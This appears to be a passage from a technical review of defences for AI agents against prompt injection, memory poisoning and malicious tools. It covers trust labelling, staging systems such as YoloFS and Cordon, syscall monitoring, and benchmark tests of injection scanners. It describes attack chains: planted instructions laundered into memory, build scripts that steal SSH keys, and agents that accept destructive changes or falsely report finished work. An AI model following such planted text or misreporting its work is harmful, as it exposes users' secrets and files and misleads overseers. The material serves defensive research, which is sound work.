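TMA-NM accepts a value if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company's own registry and its bank. In Louck's tests, attacks failed when the attacker controlled one source, but succeeded in 67 per cent of trials when the attacker controlled two independent ones. When the two shared a provider, TMA-NM counted them as one source and blocked the attack.

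PerMIT also lets users of a shared memory rely on one another's approvals. After ten approvals, an entry becomes available to everyone without another check. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry would get through in at most 0.9 per cent of attempts, assuming the attacker controls two identities and each honest reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the poison. The chance that all eight honest reviewers would miss it is 0.4^8, or about 0.07 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from a panel that settles disputed entries. In the paper's simulations, the risk is higher when reviewers make the same mistakes, which seems likely if they all use the same model.

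### How files get their labels

The harness should label data by the channel it arrived through, never by the text's description of itself. Louck distinguishes the user's own input, authenticated tools, the agent's notes and outside material. PerMIT treats the user's typed text as trusted but not pasted text, which can come from anywhere. ClawMMU gives tool results the lowest level, the user's messages the highest, and teammates' instruction files a level in between.

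ClawMMU also treats the model as an untrusted source, so whatever the agent writes to memory stays at the lowest trust level until the owner approves it. This is stricter than the low-water-mark rule, which lets an agent write trusted notes if it has read only trusted files.

A label should reflect who could have changed the text, even if nobody did. Seip and colleagues count part of a page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. By this test, the issue in the running example is untrusted even if a maintainer wrote it.

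SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of files. Each tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trusted or private. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them. This takes less work than labelling every file, but it is too coarse for a coding agent that uses the same tool to read the team's notes and a file downloaded from a stranger.

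A developer could also assign trust levels by folder, for example by trusting the project folder and distrusting the downloads folder, but a file's location doesn't show where it came from. The agent may move a download into the project, or an update may bring in an outsider's code. In the running example, the agent writes the stranger's line into a trusted folder. Seip and colleagues therefore record trust levels in file metadata and treat downloads as untrusted because they came from the internet. Folder rules still work well for fixed instruction files if the agent can never write to the folder. Zha and Wang's defence seals such files.

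### Keeping labels through ordinary file operations

The harness can store a file's trust label in the file's attributes or in a separate record that the agent can't edit. Many programs drop attributes when they copy a file, and an agent with a command line may be able to change them. A separate record can identify a file by a fingerprint of its contents, which stays the same when the file is copied or renamed. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so the harness has to label the new version according to the session that wrote it. If it has no record of that session, the lowest trust level is the safe choice.

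Louck tested keeping the labels in a separate record with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites and merges the facts it stores. The labels survived because the monitor never read them from the rewritten text. Across 96 trials, the attack success rate fell from 50 per cent to zero.

Under the low-water-mark rule, a copy can't be more trusted than the original, because copying is a read followed by a write. An archive should take the lowest trust level of any file it contains. Extracted files should then take the archive's level, unless their fingerprints are in the record.

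Shell commands are harder to label because the harness receives one line of text, while the command may open hundreds of files. Louck's rule for opaque tools gives the output the lowest trust level among the inputs that the harness passed to the call. This is sound for a tool that reads only those inputs, but a build script reads many files that its command line doesn't mention. The harness therefore has to observe file access from a lower layer of the system, as Hempel and colleagues do at the edge of a virtual machine, or assume that the command read the least trusted file it could reach. Under that assumption, most generated files will soon be at the lowest trust level.

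Git, the most common version control system, also loses labels. It stores file contents but not a harness's labels, so a fresh copy of the project has none. The author's name on a change can't replace them, since anyone can enter any name. A harness could instead trust changes that a verified maintainer has merged, but it would then trust every changed file in the merge, including the notes file that the developer in the running example never looked at.

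Restoring a checkpoint can bring back trust that the owner has since withdrawn. ClawMMU prevents this with a revocation counter for each source. In Hu and colleagues' example, an agent summarises a forged invoice, and the summary's label records the invoice's counter as 0. When the owner reports the forgery, the counter rises to 1. The next time the agent retrieves the summary, the harness finds that the two counters differ and stops trusting the label. The harness keeps the current counters outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old state can't reset them. The comparison also invalidates copies in caches and search indexes that the harness could not easily find and delete.

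### Checking values and paths instead of sessions

A session-wide trust level is crude because it rests on the assumption that everything the agent has read influences everything it does afterwards. A harness can block fewer actions if it checks where the values in each action came from.

In ClawMMU, people review each tool in advance and mark which of its arguments matter for security. The payee of a transfer, for example, must trace back to a source with enough authority. If the payee came from the fetched invoice, the harness refuses the payment unless the owner approves it, but the agent can continue with other work. This design gives up some protection, because untrusted text may still influence whether the agent calls the tool. Hu and colleagues therefore let standing permissions, such as permission to pay the rent every month, apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context.

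TMA-NM similarly checks values that come from memory. Louck designed it to counter what he calls laundering, in which untrusted text loses its visible origin. The agent may put the text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted items may appear to confirm one another. TMA-NM keeps the untrusted label in all three cases. In the running example, the diagnostic command would still count as a stranger's text at step 5, even if the agent had rewritten it as a team rule.

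Both systems need to know which text a value came from, but the harness can't see inside the model to trace it. The harness can match an account number that the model copies exactly, but matching may fail if the model assembles the number from several fragments. ClawMMU gives untraceable values the lowest authority, which is safe but leads to more approval requests. Louck acknowledges that a disguised value could evade the text matching he used in some of his tests.

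SEAgent checks the path information has taken. It builds a graph of the tools and agents involved in a request and compares the graph with a list of forbidden patterns. One rule denies any path from an unfiltered external tool to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. If the file editor counts as moderately sensitive, this rule would block the bug fix, as the low-water-mark rule does. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. If it asks the user about a path, the user can choose to always allow that path, which in effect endorses all future text that takes it.

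Zha and Wang focus on the order of events. Their defence, RTW-A, targets the sequence

tainted write to a file → later read that exposes the file to the model → high-risk action.

Steps 3 and 5 of the running example follow this sequence. RTW-A blocks the later read of a file that contains tainted text. It also keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory and limits high-risk actions after the agent has had to read outside content. These rules are meant to break the sequence without forbidding all untrusted reads. Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked all the attack chains they had demonstrated and preserved legitimate work.

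### What the proofs assume

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about PerMIT and checked their core with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. By the first, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is something the user typed or approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but possibly different untrusted content:

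DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is the agent's behaviour. If two runs have the same DT, the agent behaves the same in both, so untrusted content can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate.

Both theorems assume that source labels are correct, stored items can't be changed, and the display shows the text faithfully. The first also assumes that the user intends every value they accept, so it no longer protects the user if they or a checking model accept an attacker's address by mistake. The second theorem holds even when such decisions are wrong, but the accepted text can still be harmful.

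Louck's proof uses a model checker, a program that searches all possible states of a simplified system. For a system with three memory slots and at most two sessions, it found 3,270 reachable states. Untrusted memory did not cause a consequential action in any of them without two independent confirmations or a fresh approval from the user. A further automated check showed that no single step breaks this property, and Louck argues by hand that it also holds for larger systems. The proof assumes that the monitor labels every origin correctly and that the confirming sources are independent.

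Zha and Wang's theorem covers attacks that spread through files across any sequence of agents. It assumes that taint labels persist and that the harness enforces the rule on later reads and the limits on high-risk actions. Hu and colleagues give an informal argument for ClawMMU and have not implemented it yet.

A proof about a model of the system does not show that the actual harness matches the model. The "provable policy" in Trojan Hippo failed this way when two components disagreed about whether a session was trusted.

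### Test results

| Design and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent on AgentDojo | 39% | 0% | False positives on another benchmark: 0 to 5% |
| PerMIT on Trojan Hippo | Up to 80% | 0% with a model at the gate | The gate rejected 3 to 34% of harmless requests |
| TMA-NM on Louck's own benchmark | 84% for direct attacks, 68% for laundered ones | 0% | All actions with two confirmations passed, and others needed the user's approval |

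The zeros are weak evidence of how well a model makes the gate's decisions. Jiang and colleagues also tested a PerMIT gate that accepted every request, and attacks still succeeded only 0 to 10 per cent of the time. Most attacks must therefore have failed before the gate's decision mattered, for instance because the quarantined reader had already left out the harmful text. Trojan Hippo also has only twenty test cases per memory configuration, and zero successes in twenty are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

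Louck ran 192 trials for each type of attack, which puts the upper bound at 2 per cent. But his benchmark supplies correct origin labels, so the result follows almost directly from the rule. A test on four published attacks is somewhat more informative, because other researchers designed them. The success rate of these attacks fell from 38 per cent to zero. Louck also reports that rival defences failed, but Jiang and colleagues point out that one of these defences trusted everything in memory. Its failure doesn't show that every defence of that type would fail.

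These designs interfere with legitimate work to different degrees. With a perfect gate, PerMIT's harmonic mean was 86 to 96 per cent on four models. With two small models as the gate, it was 50 to 80 per cent. When Louck removed the option of confirming a value through two sources, TMA-NM still stopped every attack, but utility fell from 96 to 77 per cent.

SEAgent produced only two false positives in Ji and colleagues' tests. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or make an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false positives. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could then use it as a trusted channel. SEAgent reduced performance in one setting. With its memory component on, 50 per cent of tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, compared with 74 per cent for the unprotected agent.

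### Conditions the design depends on

As with scanning, the harness has to cover every path into the context, but it also has to cover every path into a file, including shell commands, synchronisation and automatic summaries. It has to treat unlabelled material as untrusted, and all its checks must use the same record of the session's trust level. The rules must also cover every file that the harness loads automatically. In three open-source agent frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 files and other stores that feed text into the model's context and that the agent can write to.

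Developers also need a practical way to work at a low trust level. For example, a coding agent could read the tracker and prepare a fix in a separate copy of the project, and a person would decide what enters the trusted version. Without such an option, users will be tempted to label the tracker as trusted, as Ji and colleagues suggest for Wikipedia.

Above all, the people or programs that endorse data have to decide correctly. They need to see the exact change, where it came from and what it would be allowed to do once endorsed. Requests also have to be rare enough for them to read each one. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how long people take to review requests at their gate, and Louck does not know how often two independent sources would be available for routine actions.

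## How the effects of an action can be known before they become final

A trust rule can block an action because of what the agent has read, but it doesn't distinguish a correct deletion from a mistaken one. Outcome prediction evaluates the action itself. The harness can check conditions that someone wrote for the tool, run the action where it can still be undone, stop it at the operating system, or have a model predict the result. These methods differ mainly in how much of the real action the harness observes before the effects become final.

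### Why a command's text does not reveal its effects

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", which compiles a project written in the Rust language. The command also runs any build scripts that come with the project's dependencies, the outside packages it uses. In the example, a malicious dependency's script reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and edits the configuration file that the shell loads at every start. None of this appears in the command, so it looks harmless to a user who has to approve it.

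Filters that search commands for dangerous words can't inspect the script either. They also miss the many other ways an agent can produce the same effect. Blocking "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python.

A harness cannot always learn a command's effects by reading the scripts first, because a script may start other scripts, call a compiled program or download code while it runs, as the diagnostic command in the running example does. To know the effects, the harness needs either a tool that can do only a few things or a way to observe the command as it runs.

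### Conditions checked by a small program

For tools that do only a few things, a developer can write down what must be true before and after each use. Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct, writes this as

{P} a {Q},

which means that if the precondition P holds before action a, the postcondition Q holds after it. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies the method to agents. The model proposes a tool call, and a small program checks P against the current state, executes the call and checks Q. The proof checker Lean verifies that a sequence of actions which passes has satisfied every condition. In the mailbox example, a precondition that no call may delete more than 50 messages would have stopped the loss of 1,270.

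The program checks Q after the action has run, so only P gives an early warning unless the program first runs the action on a copy.

Koomullil tested the pre-execution checks in a small file sandbox with nine tools and five tasks. The agent's model, GPT-5, nearly always refused to follow planted instructions, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. The checking program blocked 12 of them, short of his 95 per cent target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Five of the six actions the program missed were deletions within the limit of five per task. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rules had no age condition for moves. The program followed its rules each time, so the failures came from the rules. It also blocked none of six destructive but harmless actions, although a sample this small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 39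 per cent.

Checking a condition takes almost no computation. Writing conditions for every tool takes much more work, and for a shell it is nearly impossible, because one shell call can do anything the user can do.

### A tool's own dry run

Many command-line tools have a dry run, an option that lists the intended changes without making them. For example, Git's command for deleting untracked files can list the files it would delete. The tool applies its own rules to the real files, so the list is usually accurate. But a dry run shows only what its developer programmed it to show. The build tool "make" can print the commands it would run, but if one of them starts a script, the user sees the script's name and not what it does. A dry run is also unreliable if the tool is malicious, because its author can make it print anything.

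Foreguard, an open-source program, offers a dry run for tools that lack one. It sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, and uses each call's tool name and arguments to classify it as a read or a change. If the type is unclear, it treats the call as a change. It forwards reads and intercepts changes. For a file write, it shows the difference between the proposed text and the file's current contents.

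Foreguard's documentation reports a test on 63 tools that their developers had labelled as either read-only or making changes. Foreguard's classification matched 51 of the labels and was too cautious in the other 12 cases. This is encouraging for tools whose developers label them honestly. Because the test relied on those labels, it can't show how Foreguard handles a tool whose developer hides what it does.

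When Foreguard intercepts a change, it returns a "dry-run success" by default so that the agent keeps planning. This can mislead the agent, although the documentation presents it as an advantage. Suppose the agent moves a file and then opens it at the new location. The move never happened, but the read runs for real and finds nothing. The agent may then repeat the move, invent a workaround or tell the user that the job is done. Over a long task, the recorded plan drifts further from what would happen in a real run, because each step builds on results that don't exist.

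A user can later replay the recorded calls for real, but the same calls may have different effects than the preview showed. It would be safer to tell the agent plainly that the change is pending. Better still, the agent's later reads could show the pending change, which requires a copy.

### Staging files on a copy

YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

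1. The harness runs every command with YoloFS as its whole file system, so all file operations pass through it, including those of a hidden build script.
2. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the command change the copy. For a deletion it marks the path as empty, and for a renaming it records the new path. The original stays as it was.
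3. When the agent reads a file, it sees its own pending changes. The move that confused the agent in the dry run causes no trouble here.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own work.

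Undoing changes does not help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also has access rules for paths. If a program tries to access a path that the user has not yet decided on, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user, showing the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. With the default settings, YoloFS asks the user when the build script tries to read the SSH key, and it includes the script's edit to the shell configuration in the list of changes.

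Zhong and colleagues tested this with eleven tasks in projects of 10 to 41 lines. In each task, a routine command had a hidden destructive effect; for example, a code formatter deleted the documentation. The code responsible was in a readable script, behind a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without source code. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks, and in the eleventh it decompiled the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being prompted to look for it.

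In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. Zhong and colleagues count all eleven cases as protected because the changes were still pending. That assumes a user would read the list of changes and object, but the test included no such user. An agent that already believed a planted paragraph would probably do worse than eight in eleven, because it would expect the harmful change.

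All eleven tasks contained damage, so they don't measure how often an agent would undo something harmless. The results of a second test, with 112 single-step file tasks, are somewhat reassuring. Claude Code completed 99 per cent of them with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it, and the average number of questions it asked the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed all the tasks, also with an average of 0.4 questions per task.

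YoloFS adds little computing time. On a workload adapted from real Linux kernel development, it was as fast as an ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. But it covers only files. If the build script sends a key from a folder that the agent may read, the list stays empty because no file has changed.

### Holding back emails, payments and other outside effects

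A harness can copy a disk before an action and restore it afterwards, but it can't do the same for an email recipient's inbox or an account at another bank. Once an email or payment has left the system, the user can send a correction or ask for a refund, but these are new actions that may fail.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that delays these actions instead of trying them out. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they may leak the key. Cordon treats the whole task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

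1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and assigns it to the task's transaction.
2. It records which earlier results each summary, file or message came from. The chat message therefore counts as derived from the key even if the agent has reworded the logs.
3. It applies file changes to a copy, which the agent's later reads use.
4. It places outgoing messages and other outside actions in an outbox, along with their destination, content and origin.
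5. Before committing, it checks all of this together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. If the check succeeds, Cordon moves the files into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also ask the user to approve one specific action.

If the system crashes during release, Cordon resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt never completed. This should prevent it from making a payment twice.

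Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent did something forbidden, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. This supports judging a task as a whole, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules that define Cordon's policy also defined what counted as a violation, and the rival checks were imitations, not the actual products.

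Cordon hardly hindered harmless work. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent solved 90 and 100 per cent of the tasks with Cordon, compared with 87.5 and 100 per cent without it. A separate test of how well changes could be undone used five scripted failures, each run three times. Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 runs. Resetting the project with Git left dozens of stray differences, and the task could not continue in any run. When Git also deleted untracked files, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 runs.

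The paper's introduction reports that Cordon reduces task time by 25 to 28 per cent, but this excludes the wait for approval. With the wait included, runs in which every risky action got approval took 31.4 seconds on average, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. These figures imply a wait of about 12 seconds per task, which is little time to read a message and its history.

An action that is held back also has no result yet. An agent that books a flight may need the booking number before it can arrange a transfer. The harness can release the booking early, which makes it final, or invent a number, which recreates the false success of the dry run. The outbox therefore suits actions that come at the end of a task, such as a notification. Shell commands are also hard to hold back, because a script may need a live connection. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default. If a tool declares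 that it needs access, a proxy limits it to approved hosts and logs the traffic. These requests seem to go out while the command runs instead of waiting in the outbox.

### Stopping actions at the operating system

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network without making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor at this point receives each request the hidden script actually makes, one at a time. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) use such a monitor to stop harmful requests before the kernel carries them out.

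One example is a tool called "validate_patch", which checks a code change as described but also deletes a system file containing group passwords. Neither the tool's description nor its output reveals the deletion. An earlier monitor, AgentSentinel, flagged the deletion as harmful and killed the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer makes the kernel wait for a decision before deleting the file.

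AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a list of 60 generally harmless kinds of access. Next it checks whether a previous approval covers the whole folder. If none of these checks gives an answer, a language model judges whether the request is necessary and safe, based on the user's task, the agent's stated reason, the tool call and the request itself. After a refusal, the program gets an ordinary permission error and can often carry on. AgentBouncer also tells the agent what it refused. Network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model receives the address and content of an upload.

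The shortcuts make the design practical. An average task in the tests required 28,167 decisions, of which the model made about 8. At 3.3 seconds per decision, using the model for all of them would have taken more than a day per task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four methods of attack: an instruction planted in the task description, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine and a malicious script in the repository. In each of the 340 resulting attacks, the agent also had a real software bug to fix. The attacks succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time without protection, 33.8 per cent with AgentSentinel and 10.6 per cent with AgentBouncer. When there was no attack, the agent fixed 73 per cent of the bugs with AgentBouncer and 71 per cent without it. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of the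 calls failed as a result. The average task took 108 seconds with AgentBouncer and 60 seconds without it.

The fixed list alone stopped every attack, but the agent fixed only 8 per cent of the bugs. The model therefore accounts for most of the agent's usefulness and for the successful attacks. Most of those attacks involved steps that are not clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The model is also not shown what a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attacks on the shell configuration succeeded. Attacks that planted text in the task description, which is part of the model's input, succeeded 14 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the others.

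AgentBouncer judges requests one at a time, so if it refuses a script's fiftieth request, the first forty-nine have already taken effect and the project may be left half changed. Combining it with a staging system like YoloFS would solve this for files.

### Forecasts by a model

A language model can also simulate the tool. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues did this in 2023 with ToolEmu, a system for testing agents before deployment. One model received a tool's description and a call, and wrote the output that the tool might return. A second model judged whether the agent had behaved dangerously. Testers could therefore try an agent with banking or home-control tools without building the tools or risking real damage. Because an emulator invents the state of the world, testers can use it to learn that an agent tends to delete too much, but not that this mailbox holds 1,270 matching messages.

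A world model forecasts the next state of an environment from its current state and a proposed action. Unlike ToolEmu, it starts from whatever information it receives about the real situation. A major advantage is that the action doesn't have to run, so the method also works for payments and emails. But a model that receives only the command "cargo build" has as little information about its effects as the user who has to approve it. Giving the model the build script helps, although an attacker can then mislead it with comments in the script. How much to rely on a forecast depends on the model's measured accuracy, especially for rare harmful actions.

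The table applies the methods to the malicious build script and assumes that the script also tries to upload the key.

| Method | Reading the SSH key | Editing the shell configuration | Uploading the key | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | Only if the checker can see what the script opens | Noticed after the edit, if a condition covers it | Only if a condition covers it | Writing conditions for each tool |
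| Build tool's dry run | No, if it skips the script | No, if it skips the script | No, if it skips the script | Programming it for each tool |
| YoloFS | Asks the user first | Lists it and can undo it | No | The user's time for questions and review |
| Cordon | Blocks it, if the key lies outside the permitted folders | Holds it in the copy | Blocks it by default | Copying the workspace, and approvals |
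| AgentBouncer | Judges it first | Judges it without seeing the new text | Judges it with address and content | About 47 seconds per task |
| World model | Only if it receives the script | Only if it receives the script | Only if it receives the script | A model call, and wrong forecasts |

### How likely harm must be before blocking pays

A forecast rarely gives certainty, so the harness needs a rule for when to block. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of stopping a harmless action. Letting the action run costs pL on average. Blocking costs C only if the action was harmless, which is (1 − p)C on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper if

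pL > (1 − p)C,

and solving for p gives

p > C/(C + L).

If a harmful action would cost $10,000 and a needless stop costs $5, the threshold for stopping an action is a 5/10,005 risk of harm, or about 1 in 2,000. The forecaster then has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 20,000, although most people would call both unlikely. Its probabilities must be calibrated, which means that among actions with a forecast of 1 in 2,000, about one in 2,000 causes harm. A model that never gives a figure below 1 per cent would block everything. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk for a group of actions is below the threshold, a developer needs about 6,000 of them with no case of harm.

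Under this rule, a checker can be worth using even when nearly all its alarms are false. With the rates from the scanner example (one harmful case in 10,000, 90 per cent caught, 1 per cent false positives), the probability that a flagged action is harmful is still about 18 times the threshold. Over 10,000 actions, the needless stops cost about $500 and the checker prevents an expected loss of $9,000. The weak point in this calculation is the $5 assumed for each interruption, which may be right for the first of the day but too low for the fortieth. A user who is interrupted too often may switch the checker off and lose all its benefit.

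Making an action reversible can help more than forecasting its effects better. If staging reduces the loss to $20 of repeated work, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20 per cent, which is much easier to estimate. Precise forecasts of rare events are therefore needed mainly for actions that nobody can undo. AgentBouncer's model loosely follows the rule by requiring more certainty that a request is safe when the request seems less necessary, because refusing it then does less harm.

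### Conditions the design depends on

The check has to be placed where every effect must pass through it. YoloFS cannot observe network traffic. Cordon's guarantees do not extend to unsupported plugins or to services that change without Cordon detecting it. A developer who gives an agent a new tool therefore has to check again which effects the harness can observe.

A trial run also has to resemble the real one, because a malicious script may detect the trial and do nothing harmful during it. Committing the trial's changes avoids the timing gap of a second run, so the user gets exactly what they reviewed, but this works only for effects that the harness can store. A trial also doesn't reveal delayed damage, like that of the planted note.

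Whoever judges the effects also needs to know what the user wanted, as in the cases of the mailbox and the deleted source folder. The list of changes must be short enough to read. Nobody will check all 100,000 files of a kernel build, so the harness has to pick out the few changes that matter, such as a changed login file or a deletion outside the project.

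## Benchmark experiments on scanners

Researchers test a scanner on tool outputs for which they already know the right verdict. Most of the experiments below take these outputs from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, an office workspace, the chat service Slack and travel booking. AgentDojo contains user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks, such as sending money to a certain account. Its templates wrap the attacker task in text meant to persuade the agent. The wrapped text goes into a file, an email or another record that the agent will read.

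### Harmless outputs, injected outputs and a threshold

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built test sets without running an agent. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task. Liu executed these calls in an environment without attacks, which guaranteed that the 339 outputs recorded from 97 tasks were harmless. Liu then placed an attack in every spot that AgentDojo provides for one, repeated the calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

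Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attacker's text. AgentDojo changes the line breaks in longer texts, so the search found no match in outputs containing the best-known attack template and labelled them all as harmless. A scanner's correct detections of these attacks would have counted as false alarms.

Results can also depend heavily on the threshold chosen for the scanner's score. At its default threshold, the 2025 detector PIGuard catches 73 per cent of the injected outputs in Liu's main AgentDojo test but flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones. With the threshold raised until it flags only 1 per cent of harmless outputs, it catches 2 per cent of the injected ones.

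A developer has to set this threshold using harmless outputs from the application where the scanner will run. The detector ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of business emails, but 30 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67 per cent of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. These outputs are mostly records and confirmations. PIGuard gives the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible. The format seems to cause some of the false positives, because removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20 to 7 per cent and hardly changed its detection rate.

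A threshold set for one agent application can also produce more false alarms in another. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds at which their standard probes flagged 1 per cent of normal outputs in the applications used for training. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged 2 to 11 per cent of normal outputs in new applications, depending on the model.

Liu's own thresholds are based on few examples. The 585 harmless outputs in the main AgentDojo test seem to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template, so a threshold that flags at most 1 per cent of them depends on the one or two that score highest. For one of the scanners, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is 27 to 75 per cent. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the scanners.

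The attacks in such tests are fixed texts. An adaptive attacker should get more attacks past the scanner, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't have this problem, because harmless outputs don't depend on the attacker.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone can download them, though some require accepting a licence. The set includes no commercial services. Liu also used two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges that read the user's request along with the tool output.

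The third benchmark, alongside AgentDojo and τ-bench, was BIPIA, which inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took 62 from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and inserted them into product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges. A task counts as blocked if the scanner flags any of the task's harmless outputs at the default threshold. The detection rates use the threshold at which each scanner flags 1 per cent of a benchmark's harmless outputs.

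| Scanner | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 69% | 80% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 60% | 21% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 2% | 0% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor (2026) | 18% | 68% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 29% | 7% | 20% | 95% | 57% |
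| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3% | 0% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0% | 2% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 9% | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 10% | 55% | 78% | 8% |

JasperLS, a 2023 detector not shown here, would block 98 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. These tasks are short, averaging 3.5 tool outputs each. A real coding task with dozens of outputs gives a scanner many more chances to raise a false alarm, as calculated earlier.

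A detector's rank for catching attacks on one benchmark is generally a poor guide to its rank on another. PIGuard, for example, ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. The rank correlation for catching attacks, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false positives, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks is 0.67. Testing a detector on one agent application therefore helps predict how disruptive it will be in another, but is much less useful for predicting how many attacks it will catch.

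Detection also depends on what the attacker wants. All of AgentDojo's attacks ask for an action, such as a payment, but some of BIPIA's ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93 per cent of these harmless-task attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39 per cent, and no other scanner caught more than 20 per cent. The Qwen judge caught over 60 per cent of the attacks hidden in code but only 1 per cent of those that tried to change how the agent answered the user's own question. Its instructions were to look for unrequested actions and tasks, which may explain part of this gap, but Liu didn't try other wordings.

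Knowing the user's request didn't reliably help. Both judges did worse on the agent benchmarks than Horizon-Labs, although they have more than twenty times as many parameters. Sheltron accepts the user's request as an extra input, but when Liu supplied it, detection on AgentDojo fell from 20 to 9 per cent. The share of harmless τ-bench outputs that Sheltron flagged at the default threshold rose from 4 to 70 per cent. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it for that.

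### Overlap between training and test data

Liu suspected that some detectors had been trained on text from the test. Enough is published about the training data to check this only for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. Liu removed differences in spacing and capitals, then searched the data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each harmless BIPIA text. The search can't find paraphrases, so it may understate the overlap.

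PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA, with the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks evenly into training and test sets. PIGuard's data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in the training set, along with 31 per cent of BIPIA's harmless emails, but none of the attacks in the test set.

PIGuard's developers followed standard practice, and the 95 per cent in the table comes only from the test half of BIPIA. Including the training attacks raises detection only to 98 per cent. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of text, so the score does not show that PIGuard recognises injections in general, only that it recognises more BIPIA material.

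A second overlap allowed a better-controlled comparison. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts, without a tool output around them. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 56 per cent of those containing new ones. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. With only nine new attacks, though, the comparison could miss a moderate benefit.

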